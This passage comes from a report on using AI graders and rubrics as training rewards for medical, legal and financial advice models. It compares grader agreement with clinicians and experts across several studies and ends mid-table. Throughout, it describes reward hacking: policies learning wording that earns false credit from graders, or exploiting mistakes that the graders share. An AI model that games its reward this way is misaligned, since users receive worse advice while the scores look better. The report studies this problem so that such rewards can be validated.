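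The panel's remaining bias comes partly from mistakes that its members share. If five graders each gave false credit 10% of the time and their mistakes were independent, a majority would do so only 0.9% of the time. If they all made the same mistakes, the rate would stay at 10%. Pombal and colleagues found that graders often accepted the same failing answers, so the benefit of using a panel lies between these extremes. Graders from different model families may also share some biases. Ansari and colleagues found that doubling an answer's length was associated with a rank 1.3 places better, although longer answers may contain more useful detail.

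It isn't clear which graders make the best panel. Pombal and colleagues credit the members' accuracy most and the variety of model families less, but their analysis can't show which combination would work best. It predicts the average bias of members grading alone, not the bias of the panel's vote, and more accurate members tended to have higher ratios.

Two other remedies have clearer drawbacks. Dropping criteria on which graders disagree reduced self-preference on simple instructions, but in medicine it could remove the difficult questions of urgency and communication that matter to patients. Giving a grader more time to reason can make it more accurate without making it fairer. With more reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy on simple instructions rose from 84% to 92%, but its self-preference ratio also rose, from 0.98 to about 1.6.

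Hiding the models' names takes almost no effort and prevents any bias based on reputation, but most self-preference remains because judges respond to the answers themselves. A panel of judges reduces self-preference more, but costs roughly as much as running all its members separately. If the panel supplies the training reward, however, the policy can adapt to the mistakes its members share. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* cites earlier work in which combining several reward models reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it. A developer who trains with a panel therefore still needs judges from model families that had no part in the training.

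## How well do graders agree with clinicians, and how much agreement is enough?

On some tasks, the best graders agree with clinicians about as often as clinicians agree with one another, but they do much worse on others. Clinicians disagree often enough that matching their rate of agreement is a modest standard, and a grader can come close to it while missing many important failures. Whether a study reveals this depends partly on how it measures agreement.

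### Raw agreement, kappa and macro F1

Raw agreement is the share of verdicts on which the grader and the clinician match. It is misleading when answers meet most of the criteria, because a grader can then do well by marking nearly everything "met". Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (raw agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two raters would match if each gave the same number of "met" verdicts but assigned them at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

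Macro F1 counts failures as heavily as passes, however rare they are. It is the average of two F1 scores, one for "met" and one for "not met":

F1 = 2 × (times both chose the verdict) ÷ (times the grader chose it + times the clinician chose it)

Suppose a clinician marks 90 of 100 criteria as met and 10 as not met. Two invented graders judge the same criteria.

| | Grader X | Grader Y |
|---|---|---|
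| Met for both clinician and grader | 88 | 82 |
| Met for the clinician only | 2 | 8 |
| Met for the grader only (false credit) | 8 | 2 |
| Not met for either | 2 | 8 |
| Raw agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Kappa | 0.24 | 0.56 |
| Macro F1 | 0.62 | 0.78 |

Graders X and Y both agree with the clinicians on 90 of 100 criteria. Of the ten criteria the clinicians marked as not met, X marks eight as met and Y marks two as met. X marks 96 criteria as met in total, so its chance agreement is 0.90 × 0.96 + 0.10 × 0.04 = 0.868, and its kappa is (0.900 − 0.868) ÷ 0.132 = 0.24. A grader that marked all 100 criteria as met would also have 90% raw agreement, but its kappa would be 0.

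The difference is even larger in training. Under Gupta and Joshi's formula for random errors, the remaining signal is 1 − 0.80 − 0.02 = 0.18 for X and 1 − 0.20 − 0.09 = 0.71 for Y. X's reward therefore carries about a quarter as much signal as Y's, even though the two graders would look equally good to a developer who checked only raw agreement.

Kappa tends to be low when nearly all the verdicts are the same, even when raters mostly agree. For their benchmark, MedQADE, Philipp and colleagues had ten physicians mark answers to German medical questions. Pairs of physicians agreed on 89.1% of verdicts about the weakest model's answers and 82.9% of those about a larger model's. But kappa was slightly lower for the weakest model (0.618 against 0.656), because only 13.6% of its answers were correct and chance agreement was therefore high. It helps to have both percent agreement and kappa, and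 it is even better to have the table of verdicts used to calculate them.

### HealthBench's check of its grader

When OpenAI released HealthBench in 2025, it compared GPT-4.1's verdicts with physicians' and found a macro F1 of 0.709. Borgohain and Mariathas report that physicians compared with one another scored between 0.57 and 0.73, depending on the theme of the conversation. Physicians marked 77% of the criteria as met, so a grader that always chose "met" would have scored about 0.44. GPT-4.1 scored well above that baseline and agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with one another.

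That result has become the usual justification for automated grading in medicine, but it covers only the 34 general consensus criteria, not the case-specific ones that make up most of the benchmark. It also applies only to GPT-4.1, while several of the training experiments described earlier used the cheaper GPT-4o-mini.

### What physicians disagree about

The same data show how much physicians disagree. Borgohain and Mariathas analysed 60,896 verdicts by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases, each pairing one answer with one criterion. Nearly all the cases had exactly two physicians, and the physicians split on 22.5% of cases overall. Because 77% of verdicts were "met", chance alone would produce agreement on about 65% of cases. The kappa between physicians is therefore only about 0.36.

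Differences in strictness between physicians explain little of their disagreement. The identity of the physician accounts for 2.4% of the variance in verdicts and the criterion for 15.8%, while the remaining 81.8% is tied to neither. Excluding the verdicts of seven physicians with unusual records lowered the dispute rate by only 0.06 percentage points. No two medical specialties differed reliably.

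Borgohain and Mariathas treat the remaining 81.8% of the variance as noise in physicians' judgement, which probably overstates the noise. Their model has no term for the answer being graded, so the remainder also includes differences between answers that any physician would pass and those that any physician would fail. A dispute rate of 22.5% implies a variance of about 0.11 between physicians judging the same case, out of a total of 0.18. On that estimate, disagreement accounts for about 60% of the variance, and about 20 of the 82 percentage points reflect real differences between answers.

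Most disputes concern borderline answers. The dispute rate was 1.9% for answers where nearly all of the physicians' verdicts were "met" and 38.5% where fewer than half were. Part of this pattern is automatic, because the same verdicts are used to measure both quality and disputes, but a smaller effect remained after a correction for the overlap. Physicians also split more often when the conversation lacked information or was ambiguous (28.0% of cases) than when there was no uncertainty (13.2%), which is the difference behind the 2.55-fold odds mentioned earlier.

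Developers can't easily set aside disputed cases in advance. A model that used features such as the length of the answer and the wording of the criterion predicted disputes only slightly better than chance (AUROC 0.58), and one based on the meaning of the text did no better than chance. Disputes were also common on subjects that matter for safety, at rates of 25.8% for emergency referrals and 30.0% for asking the user for missing information.

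No physician judged the same case twice, so it's unclear how many of these splits are real differences of opinion. In one breast biopsy study that Borgohain and Mariathas cite, pathologists who re-examined a slide they had called atypical gave the same diagnosis only 53% of the time. If physicians are similarly inconsistent about written advice, many of the splits come more from chance variation in each physician's judgment than from disagreements about medicine.

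### Frontier graders on five clinical tasks

Buckley and colleagues tested graders on a wider range of work, using 9,217 scores that 11 physicians had given in seven earlier studies to answers written by 160 clinicians and nine AI models. They gave the published rubrics to eight unmodified models and fine-tuned one of those models, Qwen3-32B, to create PrecepTron. The table shows how often PrecepTron and the three strongest unmodified models agreed with the physicians.

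| Task | Between physicians | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5 | PrecepTron |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, published case conferences | 92% | 74% | 83% | 87% | 92% |
| Diagnostic reasoning, 19-point rubric | 67% | 28% | 68% | 30% | 61% |
| Management decisions | 95% | 84% | 80% | 71% | 80% |
| Consultation notes | 77% | 82% | 78% | 75% | 81% |
| Emergency department diagnosis | 88% | 91% | 86% | 87% | 91% |

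No unmodified model matched physicians on all five tasks. The models also scored the same answers differently. On the 19-point rubric, Gemini gave them an average of 74% of the available points, GPT-5 gave 59% and Claude gave 57%. A fixed correction for how strictly a model grades would not help, because Claude scored the case conferences 17 points lower than the physicians did but the emergency cases 4 points higher.

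"Agreement" here means that two scores are within one point of each other on a scale from 0 to 5, or within 10% of the maximum on the other rubrics. This is a lenient measure, since a grader that gave every answer a 4 out of 5 would agree with every physician who gave a 3, 4 or 5. A weighted kappa, which penalises large gaps more than small ones, sometimes gives a different result. On the 19-point rubric, Gemini had slightly higher agreement than the physicians (68% against 67%) but a lower kappa (0.80 against 0.92).

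Fine-tuning on only 2 to 46 cases per task raised agreement by 4 to 15 percentage points over the unmodified Qwen model. The largest gain, from 46% to 61%, came from 93 scored answers to two cases. Adding five scored examples to the prompt instead of fine-tuning was unreliable, and it lowered agreement on the consultation notes from 76% to 67%.

The training data had to include enough poor answers. Physicians gave mostly high scores, so Buckley and colleagues repeated the rarer low-scoring answers during training. Without this repetition, agreement on the consultation notes barely changed, but kappa fell from 0.72 to 0.51 as the grader gave the most common scores more often. Even with the repetition, kappa on the emergency cases fell from 0.68 to 0.60 while agreement rose from 87% to 91%.

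A grader fine-tuned on physicians' scores also learns their scoring habits. In one test, GPT-5 saw only the first few words of a case about a 70-year-old woman with a racing heart. It suggested an overactive thyroid and two heart rhythm disorders. The real diagnosis was an abnormal passage between her oesophagus and the sac around her heart, a complication of an earlier heart procedure. PrecepTron gave the list full marks, which should mean it contained the correct diagnosis. Buckley and colleagues suggest that the grader may have learned to be lenient from the physician whose scores it was trained on.

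### Eleven criteria in Rwanda

PrecepTron's tasks mostly involve US hospital medicine. Williams, Rutunda and colleagues (2026), in *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge*, studied a setting much less like the one that graders probably know best. Community health workers in Rwanda wrote questions of the kind they would ask a clinician. Five language models and local clinicians answered them, and six other Rwandan clinicians scored the answers from 1 to 5 on 11 criteria:

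- agreement with medical consensus
- understanding of the question
- medical knowledge
- logical reasoning
- irrelevant content
- omission of important information
- possible severity of harm
- likelihood of harm
- clear communication
- understanding of the local context
- potential for demographic bias

Two clinicians scored each answer and discussed any scores more than a point apart. Five graders then scored the same answers. A grader counted as matching the clinicians on a criterion if there was at least a 95% probability that its expected score was within 0.2 points of theirs.

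Claude Opus 4.1 matched the clinicians on four of the 11 criteria, the most of any single grader. MedGemma, Google's open medical model, matched on three, GPT-5 on two at most, Gemini 2.5 Pro on one and GPT-OSS on none. Gemini was too lenient on eight criteria, and GPT-5 was too harsh on eight. An equally weighted average of all five graders matched on only one criterion. The best weighted average matched on five, but Williams and colleagues chose its weights to fit these clinicians' scores, so it might do worse on new answers.

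Every grader failed at scoring demographic bias. The clinicians found some potential for bias in the answers, but the graders gave almost all of the roughly 3,000 answers a perfect score. A policy trained with these graders could therefore become more biased without its reward falling.

All the graders except GPT-5 were also too forgiving of irrelevant content, and some strongly preferred long answers despite instructions to ignore length. For each standard deviation of extra length, the odds of a higher score rose 1.2-fold for clinicians and for GPT-5, 2.6-fold for Claude and 3.4-fold for Gemini. Longer answers may deserve somewhat higher scores, but that can't explain why Claude and Gemini rewarded length so much more than the clinicians did. Using Claude, the grader that matched the clinicians on most criteria, as the reward would therefore push a policy towards longer answers.

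These results look much worse than HealthBench's, where GPT-4.1 matched physicians on all 34 criteria. Williams and colleagues suggest that HealthBench's specific criteria may be why, but this explains only part of the difference, because the 34 criteria OpenAI checked are the general ones. Yes-or-no verdicts may also be easier to match than scores from 1 to 5, and the two projects defined a match differently. The local setting may matter too. Four of the five graders moved further from the clinicians when the answers were in Kinyarwanda, although for Gemini the change could be due to chance.

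### Agreement with a known answer

AI graders do better when the task is narrow and they are given the correct answer. In MedQADE, physicians and nine AI graders used a reference answer to mark short answers to German exam-style questions as correct or incorrect. On the 200 questions that all ten physicians marked, the average kappa between two physicians was 0.612. The best AI grader, Gemini 3 Flash, had a kappa of 0.694 with the physicians' majority verdict.

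Gemini came close to the average physician when both were compared with a majority verdict. A majority verdict is steadier than any one person's, so it is easier to agree with. To make the comparison fairer, Philipp and colleagues compared each physician with the majority of the other nine, which gave an average kappa of 0.709. The other eight AI graders had kappas from 0.327 to 0.616. The best combination of five models did no better than Gemini alone.

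Most of the graders also abstained less often than the physicians. Raters could abstain if they lacked the expertise to judge an answer. The typical physician abstained on 2.7% of answers to the easiest questions and 13.7% of answers to the hardest. Seven of the nine graders abstained on about 0.5% of answers or fewer, and two of the best never did. In training, the reward from a verdict counts just as much when a physician would have declined to judge the answer.

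*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 medical studies that used a language model as a grader. Raw agreement with experts ranged from 0.66 to 0.96 in the 13 studies compared, with a median of 0.83. In ten studies that reported kappa, the median was 0.78.

The median of 0.83 is weak evidence of how well graders agree with clinicians on advice. The 13 studies cover tasks as different as matching medical terms and checking facts in hospital notes, and agreement on mental health counselling was only 0.73. One study found raw agreement of 0.80 but a kappa of only 0.59. In another, a grader agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority of experts only 51%. Teams whose graders did badly may also be less likely to publish their agreement figures.

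### Is matching physicians good enough?

One view is that a grader needs to agree with physicians only as often as they agree with each other. The argument is that advice has no answer key, so physicians' judgement is the best standard available, and a grader that matches it is as useful as another physician. Borgohain and Mariathas take roughly this position when they attribute HealthBench's macro F1 of 0.709 to disagreement among physicians rather than to a weakness in GPT-4.1.

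Even a perfect grader cannot agree with every physician, because when two physicians split on a case, any verdict matches only one of them. With splits on 22.5% of cases, it could match at most 77.5% + 11.25%, or about 89%, of individual verdicts. Physicians are biased too. In Rwanda, their odds of giving a higher score were 2.65 times as high when a clinician had written the answer, a stronger bias than any grader showed towards its own model family. A grader that disagrees with them may therefore sometimes be right. Claude also cost far less in Rwanda, at about 12 cents per answer compared with $9.17 for a clinician.

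The opposing view is that agreement shows only that two judges are alike, not that either is right, and that an average can hide the errors that do the most harm. The same arithmetic supports it. A grader could contradict both physicians on about one in seven of the cases they agree on and still match individual physicians 77.5% of the time:

0.775 × (1 − 0.145) + 0.1125 = 0.775

A third physician would contradict them about as often, on average. But different physicians make different mistakes, which partly cancel when many physicians judge many answers, while a single AI grader repeats the same mistakes. The graders in Rwanda gave nearly the same scores when they were run again (an average kappa of 0.90). Such consistency is usually desirable, but it also makes a grader's mistakes easier for a policy to learn.

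In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, Afrasyab (2026) found that AI graders erred mainly by accepting replies they should have rejected. He deleted the second half of the user's last message from 50 HealthBench conversations and collected four models' replies. A good reply would recognise that something was missing, ask about it, or at least avoid a confident answer. Two independent clinicians and four AI graders judged 50 of the replies. The stricter clinician accepted 52% and the other accepted 70%, while the graders accepted between 66% and 84%. As a grader, GPT-5.5 accepted 17 replies that the stricter clinician rejected, and rejected only one that this clinician accepted.

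Of the 31 replies that all four graders accepted, the stricter clinician accepted only 74% and the more lenient one 84%. The experiment is small, and the deletions often left a question that a model could still answer. Afrasyab found a larger gap between graders and clinicians on the replies where important clinical information really was missing. How lenient the graders seem also depends on which clinician they are compared with, since only GPT-5.5 was clearly more lenient than the less strict clinician.

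A grader can also agree almost perfectly with clinicians on the main question and still miss every case of a rarer problem. *SycoEval-EM* (2026) tests whether models give in to pressure in simulated emergency consultations. Across 95 conversations, a panel of three graders agreed almost perfectly with each of two physicians on whether the model had given in (kappas of 0.957 and 0.936). The physicians also labelled 5.3% and 10.5% of the conversations as avoidance, a label the panel never used. Dangerous doses may be just as rare in a set of answers, and a grader could miss all of them with very little effect on its overall agreement.

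Agreement with physicians shows how well a grader applies a rubric, but not whether the rubric's criteria are the right ones. GPT-5 earned at least 80% of the available points on four of five management questions after seeing at most the first 50 tokens of the case, about 40 words. Buckley and colleagues suspect that the rubrics reward good guesses. If they do, a grader that applied them exactly as physicians do would reward those guesses too.

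How much agreement is enough depends on how the grader is used. To compare two versions of a model, a grader needs only to make similar mistakes on both, so physician-level agreement may well be enough. *MATRI* (2026), which describes a maternal health assistant, used its grader to choose between versions during development and left the final judgement on safety to clinicians. Training requires closer agreement, because the policy will learn to produce answers that the grader wrongly scores highly.

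### Ordinary answers and trained answers

An agreement figure describes only the answers it was measured on. *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026) found that GPT-5.4-mini agreed with trained annotators on 95.4% of 3,864 rubric items. All the answers came from one model, GLM-5, and the paper cautions that the result does not validate the grader for every model's output. *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation* argues more generally that judges need to agree with experts under the conditions in which they will be used. In training, those conditions keep changing, because each update to the policy changes the answers being graded.

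A simple formula shows the effect:

agreement = (1 − s) × a + s × b

Here s is the share of answers with a feature that misleads the grader, b is the grader's agreement with clinicians on those answers, and a is its agreement on the rest. Suppose a is 92% and b is 20%. If 2% of ordinary answers have the feature, overall agreement is 90.6%, and a check of 500 answers would include only about ten such answers. If training raises the share to 50%, overall agreement falls to 56%, even though the grader has not changed.

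Before training, GPT-4o-mini looked like an acceptable grader. It agreed with Mahmoud and colleagues' panel on 82.9% of medical verdicts, almost exactly the median in the scoping review, but its false credit grew as the policy learned. The panel consisted of models, so the 82.9% figure is only roughly comparable with the review's median. Even a much stronger grader can fail on unusual inputs. In one study in the review by Li and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 had a kappa of 0.78 with human annotators when it checked ordinary medical concepts, but 0.24 when it checked concepts the researchers had altered.

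Average agreement can overstate how useful a grader is for training, even before the policy changes. GRPO learns only from differences between answers, and answers rarely differ on clear verdicts. Suppose 80 of 100 verdicts are clear and the grader gets 98% of them right, while 20 are borderline and it gets 60% right. Overall agreement is 90.4%, but the differences GRPO learns from are mostly in the borderline group. Physicians also disagree most on those verdicts, which limits how much more careful grading can improve them.

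An overall agreement percentage is therefore not enough to show that a grader is fit for training. Random disagreement at the level found among physicians may be tolerable, since it mostly slows learning. A much smaller error is too large if it always favours the same kind of answer, or if it affects the criterion for sending a patient to hospital. Agreement has to be high on each important criterion separately. *AI CONSILIUM* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026) took this approach with a grader for second opinions on difficult cases, calibrating it against physicians one criterion at a time on 110 cases and keeping another 190 for the evaluation.

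The choice of answers used to test the grader matters just as much. Zheng and colleagues trained a small grader on physicians' verdicts about 12 models' answers, then tested it on 82,500 verdicts about 11 other models. This is closer to what training requires, because a policy gradually turns into a model that the grader has never seen. But those 11 models hadn't been trained against the grader. Such training pushes a policy towards whatever the grader scores highly, and the only way to check whether the grader still agrees with clinicians after that is to have clinicians judge the trained policy's answers.

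## How far do the findings hold for legal and financial advice?

Faults caused by the scoring arithmetic should also appear in law and finance, because the rewards and the training algorithm are the same. Researchers have mostly not measured how much harm these faults do there. In medicine, independent judges have compared models before and after training on rubric scores, and in ResidencyRL the judges were physicians. In the two training experiments below that come closest to legal and financial advice, no lawyers or financial experts were asked to judge the results.

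### Rubrics written by lawyers and financial professionals

The nearest counterpart to HealthBench is Scale AI's *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), which contains 600 finance questions and 500 legal ones collected from 182 professionals. The legal contributors had a law degree. The finance contributors had a master's degree, the CFA qualification or at least six years' experience. The experts wrote 10 to 30 criteria for each question they contributed, and a second expert reviewed the work.

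Each criterion's author chose one of six levels of importance and then a weight from −10 to +10. PRBench adds up the weights as HealthBench does, so even a "critically detrimental" fault, which by definition makes an answer invalid, harmful or unethical, subtracts at most 10 points. In one published example, on how a bank can keep enough liquid assets in a crisis, eight criteria alone are worth 68 points. An answer that met every positive criterion but had one such fault would still score at least 0.85. The example also breaks PRBench's rule that a criterion should test one thing, since 10 points depend on naming "all 4" of a list of steps.

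Independent experts agreed that 93.9% of the criteria were accurate, relevant and well constructed. At that rate, a typical rubric of 17 criteria contains about one that another expert would dispute. But the experts judged only the existing criteria, so missing criteria could not lower the figure.

Two experts and several AI graders then marked answers to 101 of the tasks.

| Compared with the experts | Kappa | Macro F1 |
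|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.605 | 0.802 |
| o4-mini | 0.603 | 0.801 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.535 | 0.765 |
| The other expert | 0.589 | 0.813 |

On PRBench, the two best graders agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other. All these figures are higher than the corresponding ones for HealthBench, perhaps largely because PRBench's criteria are specific to each question, while the HealthBench check covered only general criteria. Akyürek and colleagues pooled law and finance, so their figures can't show whether graders do worse in one field or on a particular subject, such as deadlines.

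*ProfBench*, a benchmark from NVIDIA (Wang, Jung and colleagues, 2025), suggests that finance may be the harder field to grade. Professionals wrote 20 tasks in each of four fields, and every task calls for a report of several pages. The table shows the macro F1 between graders and those professionals, as a percentage.

| Grader | Finance | Consulting | Physics |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 71.0 | 80.0 | 80.9 |
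| GPT-5, high reasoning | 69.4 | 80.9 | 90.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.9 | 82.6 | 87.3 |

Disagreement among experts probably doesn't explain the weak finance results. When other experts re-marked part of the dataset, agreement was almost perfect (a kappa of 0.912), although that figure isn't broken down by field. More reasoning raised GPT-5's score for physics from 86.8 to 90.2 but lowered its score for finance from 71.2 to 69.4.

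ProfBench gives its graders the answer and the criterion but not the original task. That works when the criterion states every relevant fact, but a grader that doesn't have a client's circumstances can't judge whether a product suits that client.

### PRBench scores in 2025 and 2026

In November 2025 the best models scored 0.51 on PRBench's finance questions and 0.50 on its legal ones. On the harder half of each set, the best scores were 0.39 for finance and 0.37 for law. By December 2026 the top legal score listed by Scale Labs, Scale AI's benchmark site, was 61.2 out of 100, from the model Muse Spark 1.3. The same model had the top finance score, 59.5, in Scale Labs' October list.

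Newer models don't always score higher. GPT-5 Pro, one of the leaders in 2025, scores 49.9 on the legal questions, while Claude Fable 5.2 scores 49.0 and GPT-6.2 Astra scores 43.1. Both newer models are much stronger in general, so the legal score must depend partly on something other than general ability, perhaps on how many points an answer covers. The grader is still o4-mini, which scores only 38.1 when it answers the legal questions itself. It grades with the rubric, but in a sophisticated answer it may miss errors that the rubric doesn't spell out.

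### Training on legal rubrics

Training with rubrics has improved legal models on tests with known answers. In *LexReward*, Cai, Dai and colleagues (2026) worked with legal experts to define criteria for an answer's style, its elements (the parties, facts, statutes and decision) and its chain of reasoning. Answers of different quality often got the same score on these rubrics, so the researchers used the scores to pick pairs of better and worse answers, trained reward models on the pairs, and used those models' scores in GRPO. They trained the policy, Qwen3-8B, separately for each set of criteria.

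| Training | Elements, average of five tests | Chain of reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8 | 53.6 |
| Imitating reference answers | 60.6 | 56.0 |
| Imitation, then a reward for the correct outcome | 60.9 | 55.3 |
| Imitation, then the rubric-based reward | 66.7 | 56.4 |

The tests of elements include predicting the charge and the sentence length, so the 6-point gain over imitation is a gain in correctness. The reasoning score, which a model assigns, rose by only 0.4 points. The reward for correct outcomes did better at naming the right statutes (80.5 against 78.6).

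The style reward measures how closely text resembles real Chinese court judgments, including their average sentence length. This makes it a poor target for explaining a client's options, though it is a sensible one for drafting judgments.

*Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (2025) also found that a model trained with a rubric of the legal issues in each case predicted the court's final order more accurately than a model rewarded only for predicting the order. *LegalEvolver* (2026) combines a rubric score with a reward for the correct judgment. *Multi-Source Retrieval and Reasoning for Legal Sentencing Prediction* (2026) rewards a model when the facts of the case support each factor in its reasoning.

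Most of this work concerns what courts have decided. Clients usually need advice before a court has decided anything, when the facts are incomplete and the best course may be to settle or not sue at all.

### Two experiments from finance

The most direct financial experiment comes from the software company Intuit. In *GRPO for Financial Advice Generation*, Ben Shoham, Harsola and colleagues (2026) trained a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model to read a business's accounts and recommend one action to raise its gross profit. Claude Opus 4.5 graded each recommendation on ten yes-or-no criteria, such as whether it cites a figure from the accounts. A safety gate set the quality score to zero if the advice would seriously harm the business.

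The researchers also tested whether the model had merely learned to score well with the grader. They matched each recommendation to one of 60 business actions. They then used past records to estimate how that action had affected yearly gross-profit growth among businesses that were about equally likely to take it.

| Model | Rubric score out of 10 | Estimated effect on growth | Recommendations with a negative estimated effect |
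|---|---|---|---|
| Trained Qwen | 9.51 | +0.023 | 15.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.37 | +0.010 | 23.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.98 | −0.003 | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 8.95 | +0.008 | 32.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8.71 | +0.003 | 32.0% |
| Untrained Qwen | 8.46 | +0.017 | 19.4% |

Training improved all three measures, which is encouraging. But among the other five models, those with higher rubric scores did not tend to have better estimated effects (rank correlation −0.3). Claude Opus 4.5, which served as the grader, ranked last on estimated effect.

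The estimated effects may partly reflect unrecorded differences between businesses that chose an action and those that didn't. The estimates also depend on the type of action and not its size, so advice to cut a supplier's budget by 5% could count the same as advice to cut it by 95%. The published confidence intervals cover variation between runs of the model, but not uncertainty in the estimated effects.

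The other experiment, from the investment company Vanguard, was motivated by finance but used no financial data. Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to rewrite general-knowledge questions from the Natural Questions dataset as search queries. Their paper, *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, was written for the finance conference ICAIF.

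Experts graded about 100 rewritten queries by whether the search results answered the question, and explained their grades. The researchers turned the explanations into four criteria: keeping the user's intent (weight 0.35), keeping names and other key details (0.25), being specific (0.25) and clean wording (0.15). A grader scored each from 0 to 2, and the reward combined the result with a search score:

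reward = a × search score + (1 − a) × rubric score

They tried setting a to 0.55, 0.70 and 0.85 and got similar results. The table shows how often the search found the answer, and the last row is for a = 0.85.

| Method | In the top 3 results | In the top 10 | Groups with a training signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original question, no rewriting | 71.9% | 83.3% | – |
| Rewriting by prompting, no training | 67.9% | 80.6% | – |
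| Hit-or-miss reward | 68.0% | 80.8% | 6.5% |
| DeepRetrieval, an earlier stepped reward | 68.5% | 81.0% | 17.5% |
| Search score only | 71.9% | 82.0% | 41.4% |
| Search score and expert rubric | 74.0% | 83.9% | 44.6% |

The paper's headline gain of 6 points is relative to the hit-or-miss reward, which did worse than using the original question unchanged. The best version beat the original question by 2.1 points in the top three results and 0.6 in the top ten. The rubric gave a training signal to few additional groups, so its content probably helped more than its finer scale. Two judges that didn't use the rubric rated the final answers from rubric training slightly higher than those from training on the search score alone (0.755 against 0.743 out of 1).

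This suggests that a small amount of expert time can produce a useful rubric. But it is weak evidence about financial advice, because at least 55% of the reward's weight comes from the search score, which measures whether the search results contain a known answer. A question such as whether to sell a pension has no known answer.

### Jurisdiction, dates and opposing arguments

Whether a legal answer is correct can depend on the state and can change with a new ruling. A rubric reflects the law when it was written, so an unrevised rubric may later penalise a correct answer. PRBench encouraged its question writers to hint at the jurisdiction, partly to make grading less subjective. Real users may not know that jurisdiction matters and may omit it, so PRBench is a weaker test of whether a model asks for it.

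Law also has an advantage, because a program can look up whether a cited case exists. It is harder to check whether the case supports the point and is still good law. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026), a report on Thomson Reuters' legal and tax model, notes that some very old precedents remain binding while later rulings have replaced others. When choosing training examples, the team gives the AI judge the expert-written text behind each question so that it can reject answers that sound strong but are subtly wrong.

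In one of their examples, the question is whether prosecutors are immune from a lawsuit over how they directed an investigation. The rejected answer contains real rules from the same court opinion, but those rules concern whether other parties can be sued. Graders in medicine accepted answers that were on the right topic but didn't make the required claim, and a grader that did the same here could give the rejected answer credit.

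Competent lawyers argue opposite sides of the same case. If a question is open, a criterion that requires one conclusion penalises a sound argument for the other, and a majority vote of graders could discard an argument that might win in court. The rubric has to specify who the answer is for, and whether the task is to argue that person's case or to assess its chances of success.

Suppose a small company is sued in a US federal court, receives the papers on 3 March and asks for help on 10 April. A defendant there usually has 21 days to respond, so the deadline passed on 24 March. The company urgently needs to ask the court to accept a late response, before the other side wins by default. An invented rubric gives 5 points for each of six defences, 6 for the evidence those defences need and 4 for advising the company to see a lawyer. Both answers below give that advice.

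| Answer | No deadline criterion | Deadline criterion worth 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Lists all six defences and their evidence, and misses the deadline | 40/40 = 1.00 | 40/50 = 0.80 |
| Explains the missed deadline and what to do, and lists three defences | 19/40 = 0.48 | 29/50 = 0.58 |

The dangerous answer scores higher even when the rubric includes the deadline, because points for minor items make up for the omission. The deadline would have to be worth more than 21 points to reverse the ranking, and PRBench allows at most 10. If the company had asked on 20 March, the first answer would have been much less dangerous.

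A pass-or-fail gate avoids this trade. In *FrontierFinance* (2026), a benchmark of financial tasks, an answer based on the wrong company filing or fiscal period scores zero before the grader adds any points. Lv and colleagues label some legal criteria as conditions that decide whether other criteria apply. This label would suit a deadline, but they instruct that it be used rarely.

### Suitability and luck

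Good financial advice depends on what the client can afford to lose, when they need the money and how much risk they can tolerate. PRBench has a category for disclosing financial risks but no separate one for whether the advice suits the client. Its "instruction following" category comes closest, since it includes tailoring an answer to the user's personal situation.

Suppose a retired woman has $60,000 that she will need next year to pay for care, and a rubric scores the financial advice she gets. It gives 4 points for stating the expected return, 5 for the fees, 6 for the risk of losing money, 6 for limits on withdrawals, 5 for how borrowing affects losses, and 4 for suggesting an adviser.

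| Answer | Original rubric | With a 10-point penalty for an unsuitable product |
|---|---|---|
| Recommends a property fund that borrows money and allows no withdrawals for five years, with every warning | 30/30 = 1.00 | 20/30 = 0.67 |
| Recommends an insured savings account, states its interest and fees, and suggests an adviser | 13/30 = 0.43 | 13/30 = 0.43 |

The warning about withdrawals is accurate, and it describes the reason she shouldn't buy the fund. The savings account loses points because it has fewer risks to disclose. A penalty on the fund would have to exceed 17 points to put the savings account ahead. A gate like Intuit's could also work, provided the grader is told when she needs the money and counts the fund's mismatch with that timing as serious harm.

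Rewarding investment results instead would partly reward luck. Suppose good advice adds 1 percentage point to a client's yearly return, while returns vary with a standard deviation of 15 points. The standard error of the average over n independent results is 15 ÷ √n, so the 1-point benefit equals two standard errors only after 900 results. Clients who invest in the same year also face the same market, so their results aren't independent, and a reckless recommendation can look excellent for years.

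### What should carry over from medicine

Four medical findings should hold in any profession that uses the same kind of reward: credit for minor points can outweigh a critical omission, errors that no criterion checks don't lower the score, the policy learns nothing from answers with tied scores, and wording that reliably earns false credit can become more common in the policy's answers.

The size of these effects needs to be measured again for legal and financial advice, because the medical figures for false credit and for planted errors that lower the score depend on the rubrics, the graders and the mistakes that models tend to make. Fabricated evidence may be easier to catch in law because a program can look up the citation. False credit may be more common in finance, given the graders' weaker results on ProfBench. The medical experiments also don't show how often a legal grader would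 miss an overruled case, or a financial grader an unsuitable product.

It is also uncertain whether training on rubrics would make legal or financial advice worse overall, as it did in some medical experiments. Intuit's model improved on a measure that didn't use the rubric, so a decline is not inevitable. But its task was narrow and its reward included a safety gate. A model that answers the public's questions about debts, divorces and pensions would face far more varied cases.

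## What should be validated before such a reward is used?

A developer needs several tests before relying on a rubric reward, because each misses faults that another can find. The rubric may omit a danger, the grader may misapply a sound rubric, and the policy may later write answers unlike any the developer checked. Researchers have tried most of the tests below, but usually to study rewards rather than to decide whether to use one. The pass conditions are therefore inferences from the medical evidence, not established standards.

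| Test | Purpose | Pass condition | Blind spot | Tried? |
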